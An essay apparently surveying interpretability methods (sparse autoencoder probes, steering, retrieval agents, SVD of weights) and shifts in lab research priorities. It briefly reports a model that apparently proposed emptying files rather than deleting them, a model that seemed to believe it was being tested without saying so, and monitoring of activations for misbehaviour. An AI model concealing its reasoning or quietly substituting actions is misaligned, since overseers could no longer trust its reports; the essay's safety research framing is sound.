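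The standard way to detect a known concept is to train a linear probe on labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested whether probes trained on SAE latents work better. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. The ordinary probe was a logistic regression on that activation. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to only those.

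The researchers expected the SAE probes to do best when the data were poor, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to overfit. So they also tried training sets of as few as two examples, unbalanced classes, randomly flipped labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

In most of these tests, the researchers imitated a practitioner who tries every available method on each dataset and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. With ample, balanced data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the five standard methods alone. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With flipped labels and altered texts, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

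A latent can be narrower than it looks. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes' win rate against ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the SAE probes now had access to the whole text, while the ordinary probes still read only one token. Once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to read, the win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways From Our Recent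 Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, in which promising results disappeared whenever the team found a stronger baseline.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) not found in the training set. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent fit even the training set well. Probes with about 20 latents did fit it well, but they did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

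Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions left out some information. A linear probe trained on them lost only 0.002 of AUC on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 on the new ones. SAEs may also miss individual features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted known features in artificial data and found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

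Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few features. If so, even a perfect SAE would make a poor sparse probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results are therefore strong evidence for using an ordinary probe when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence that SAE latents aren't features.

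### Steering towards a concept

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, for example to make it mention baseball. One way to steer with an SAE is to hold a latent at a fixed value.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and directions learned from labelled examples. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

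Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that add a direction, only ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering, was competitive with them. SAE latents did worse than the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The difference in means was also among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAEs again did worse.

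The concepts in AxBench came from published descriptions of the SAE's own latents. This should have favoured the SAE, but only if the descriptions were right. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these descriptions with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active. After removing rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best pairs and chose a steering strength for each. With these latents, SAE steering came close to the AxBench score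 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that AxBench understated how well some latents can steer. But the procedure keeps only the best-matching pairs of concepts and latents, so it selects concepts as well as latents. A practitioner who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among those pairs. In addition, the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, so the two scores don't measure performance on the same task.

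### Exploring without a list of concepts

Unlike a probe or a steering direction, an SAE doesn't require someone to name the concept first, and most of its successes have come from exploration. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts in their data seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data before training the final probes. This helped the linear probe too, so their comparison somewhat understates the value of the SAE.

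Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found that a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a logistic regression, perhaps because the regression had learned some of the errors. But the researchers could find both problems without an SAE, by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active or disagreed most with the labels.

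SAEs have also helped researchers decide which texts to read. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts in which latents were unusually active. One latent, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. That is a reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't establish why the model acted as it did. Smith and colleagues also mention generating hypotheses about labelled text and auditing models as promising uses. Researchers can compare two models with crosscoders, but the studies above did not test these against simpler methods.

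A 2026 study challenges SAEs on exploration itself. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave a language-model agent a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, the agent

1. retrieves similar activations and guesses what their texts have in common,
2. averages some of them to get a direction for that theme,
3. subtracts the direction from the new activation, and
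4. searches again with what is left.

They compared the agent with an SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. All the tests in the table used versions of Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Retrieval agent | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting ten AxBench concepts (AUC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, with only closely related texts as negatives (AUC) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
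| Steering towards those concepts (judge's score) | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |
| Guessing a secret word from a model trained not to say it | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing which gender a model was trained to assume | 94% | 91% | 72% |

In listing the main themes of a passage, the agent covered about 1.9 times as much as the SAE, even though this kind of open-ended task should suit an SAE best. However, the agent's first database had few legal texts and did poorly on summaries of bills in Congress, so the researchers added some. They made no similar addition for the SAE, although they reasonably count easy extension as an advantage of retrieval. The steering result for SAEs is much worse than Jørgensen and Hansen's, probably in part because it relies on the published descriptions and covers only ten concepts.

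### What singular vectors have been tested on

No study seems to have tested the singular vectors of a model's weights on AxBench or in a large comparison of probes. AxBench and Kantamneni et al. both included methods based on PCA, but these decompose recorded activations, so their scores don't apply to singular vectors of weights.

A logistic regression probe with the usual L2 penalty would do exactly as well on an activation rewritten in terms of all the input singular vectors of a full-rank MLP input matrix as on the original activation. The rewriting only rotates the activation, and rotation doesn't change the probe's predictions. It is still unclear whether a probe on a handful of singular vectors would do better than one on a handful of SAE latents.

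Manvi and Tajreen came closest to a steering test when they checked the token lists of block directions in Gemma 2 2B against actual changes in the token scores, averaged over at most eight short texts. All 52 matrices that write to the residual stream passed, but the standard was very low. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough, as was an overlap of about two tokens between the two top-20 lists, and the first six layers didn't have to pass this part at all. The test also didn't measure whether the model could write fluently about a chosen concept.

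Most other causal evidence comes from narrow tasks. *Beyond Components* used three tasks with fixed sentence patterns, and Millidge and Black deleted single vectors such as the one for fire. These experiments show that some singular directions affect predictions, but a practitioner can't use them to decide whether to choose singular vectors over a probe, a prompt or an SAE.

### What each method costs

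The SVD's clearest advantage is that it needs far less computation than training an SAE. By standard operation counts, decomposing one MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B takes about 5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, or seconds on a GPU. An SAE with 16,384 latents for the same model's residual stream has about 75 million weights. Training it on a billion activations, the order of magnitude that Balasubramanian and Feizi give for Gemma Scope, takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than 800,000 times as many as the SVD. For a middle layer, running the language model to collect the activations takes several times as many operations as the training, though researchers can reuse the activations to train other SAEs.

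In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak report efficiency gains of "orders-of-magnitude" over training-based baselines on the GPT-2 family. They name SAEs and cross-layer transcoders as examples of methods that need training. A gain of this size is unsurprising given the operation counts. It is a reduction in the computation needed to find a model's dominant pathways, so it doesn't show that the SVD gives equally good results on detection or steering.

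Researchers can compute the SVD without data, but they usually need data to interpret the results. Token lists come from the weights alone, but they are unreliable in early layers. Researchers have to run the model on text to find out when a singular direction is active and how much of a layer's output it carries. They may not need much text, since Manvi and Tajreen used 16,384 tokens, and a billion activations would be about 60,000 times as many. *From Weights to Concepts* presents its method as data-free, but the method is for CLIP, an image-and-text model, and not for a language model.

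For many models, researchers can avoid most of the computation SAEs require by downloading ones that others have trained. Smith and colleagues also found that fine-tuning an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well as training a new one. The full amount of computation matters more to researchers who study a new model or need SAEs at every layer. Labelling adds more computation, since a language model typically has to describe each latent.

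Probes cost less than SAEs when the concept is known. AxBench used 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. The retrieval agent needs no training, but it calls a language model several times per question, so it costs more per use than an SAE.

### Where laboratories now put their effort

After their probing results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs but kept using them as a tool. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader change at Google DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working directly on safety problems. The team now measures its progress on tasks it can test on current models.

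Goodfire, which developed adversarial parameter decomposition, has also published work on individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE. His evidence comes partly from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older network were interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were after later improvements to the architecture. For language models, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a second Goodfire post, which reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This shows that few neurons matter much at a time, but not that each has a single meaning.

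Anthropic has moved towards tools that turn activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company's researchers learned a great deal from SAEs, but that the outputs still need interpreting. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use reinforcement learning to train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The pair is rewarded for accurate reconstruction. The design resembles an SAE, except that the information passes through text instead of a few active latents.

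During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, a description could help rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Another of the company's tools, the Jacobian lens, is used to read concepts from intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in an activation affect a later result, and the lens averages many of them into one linear map per layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster of activations and giving little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. Like the SVD, the lens describes a layer with a linear map,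 but computing it requires recorded activations as well as the weights.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from decomposing models completely to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less misbehaviour. This makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Another reason is the need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic had already used text descriptions of activations on such a question in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.
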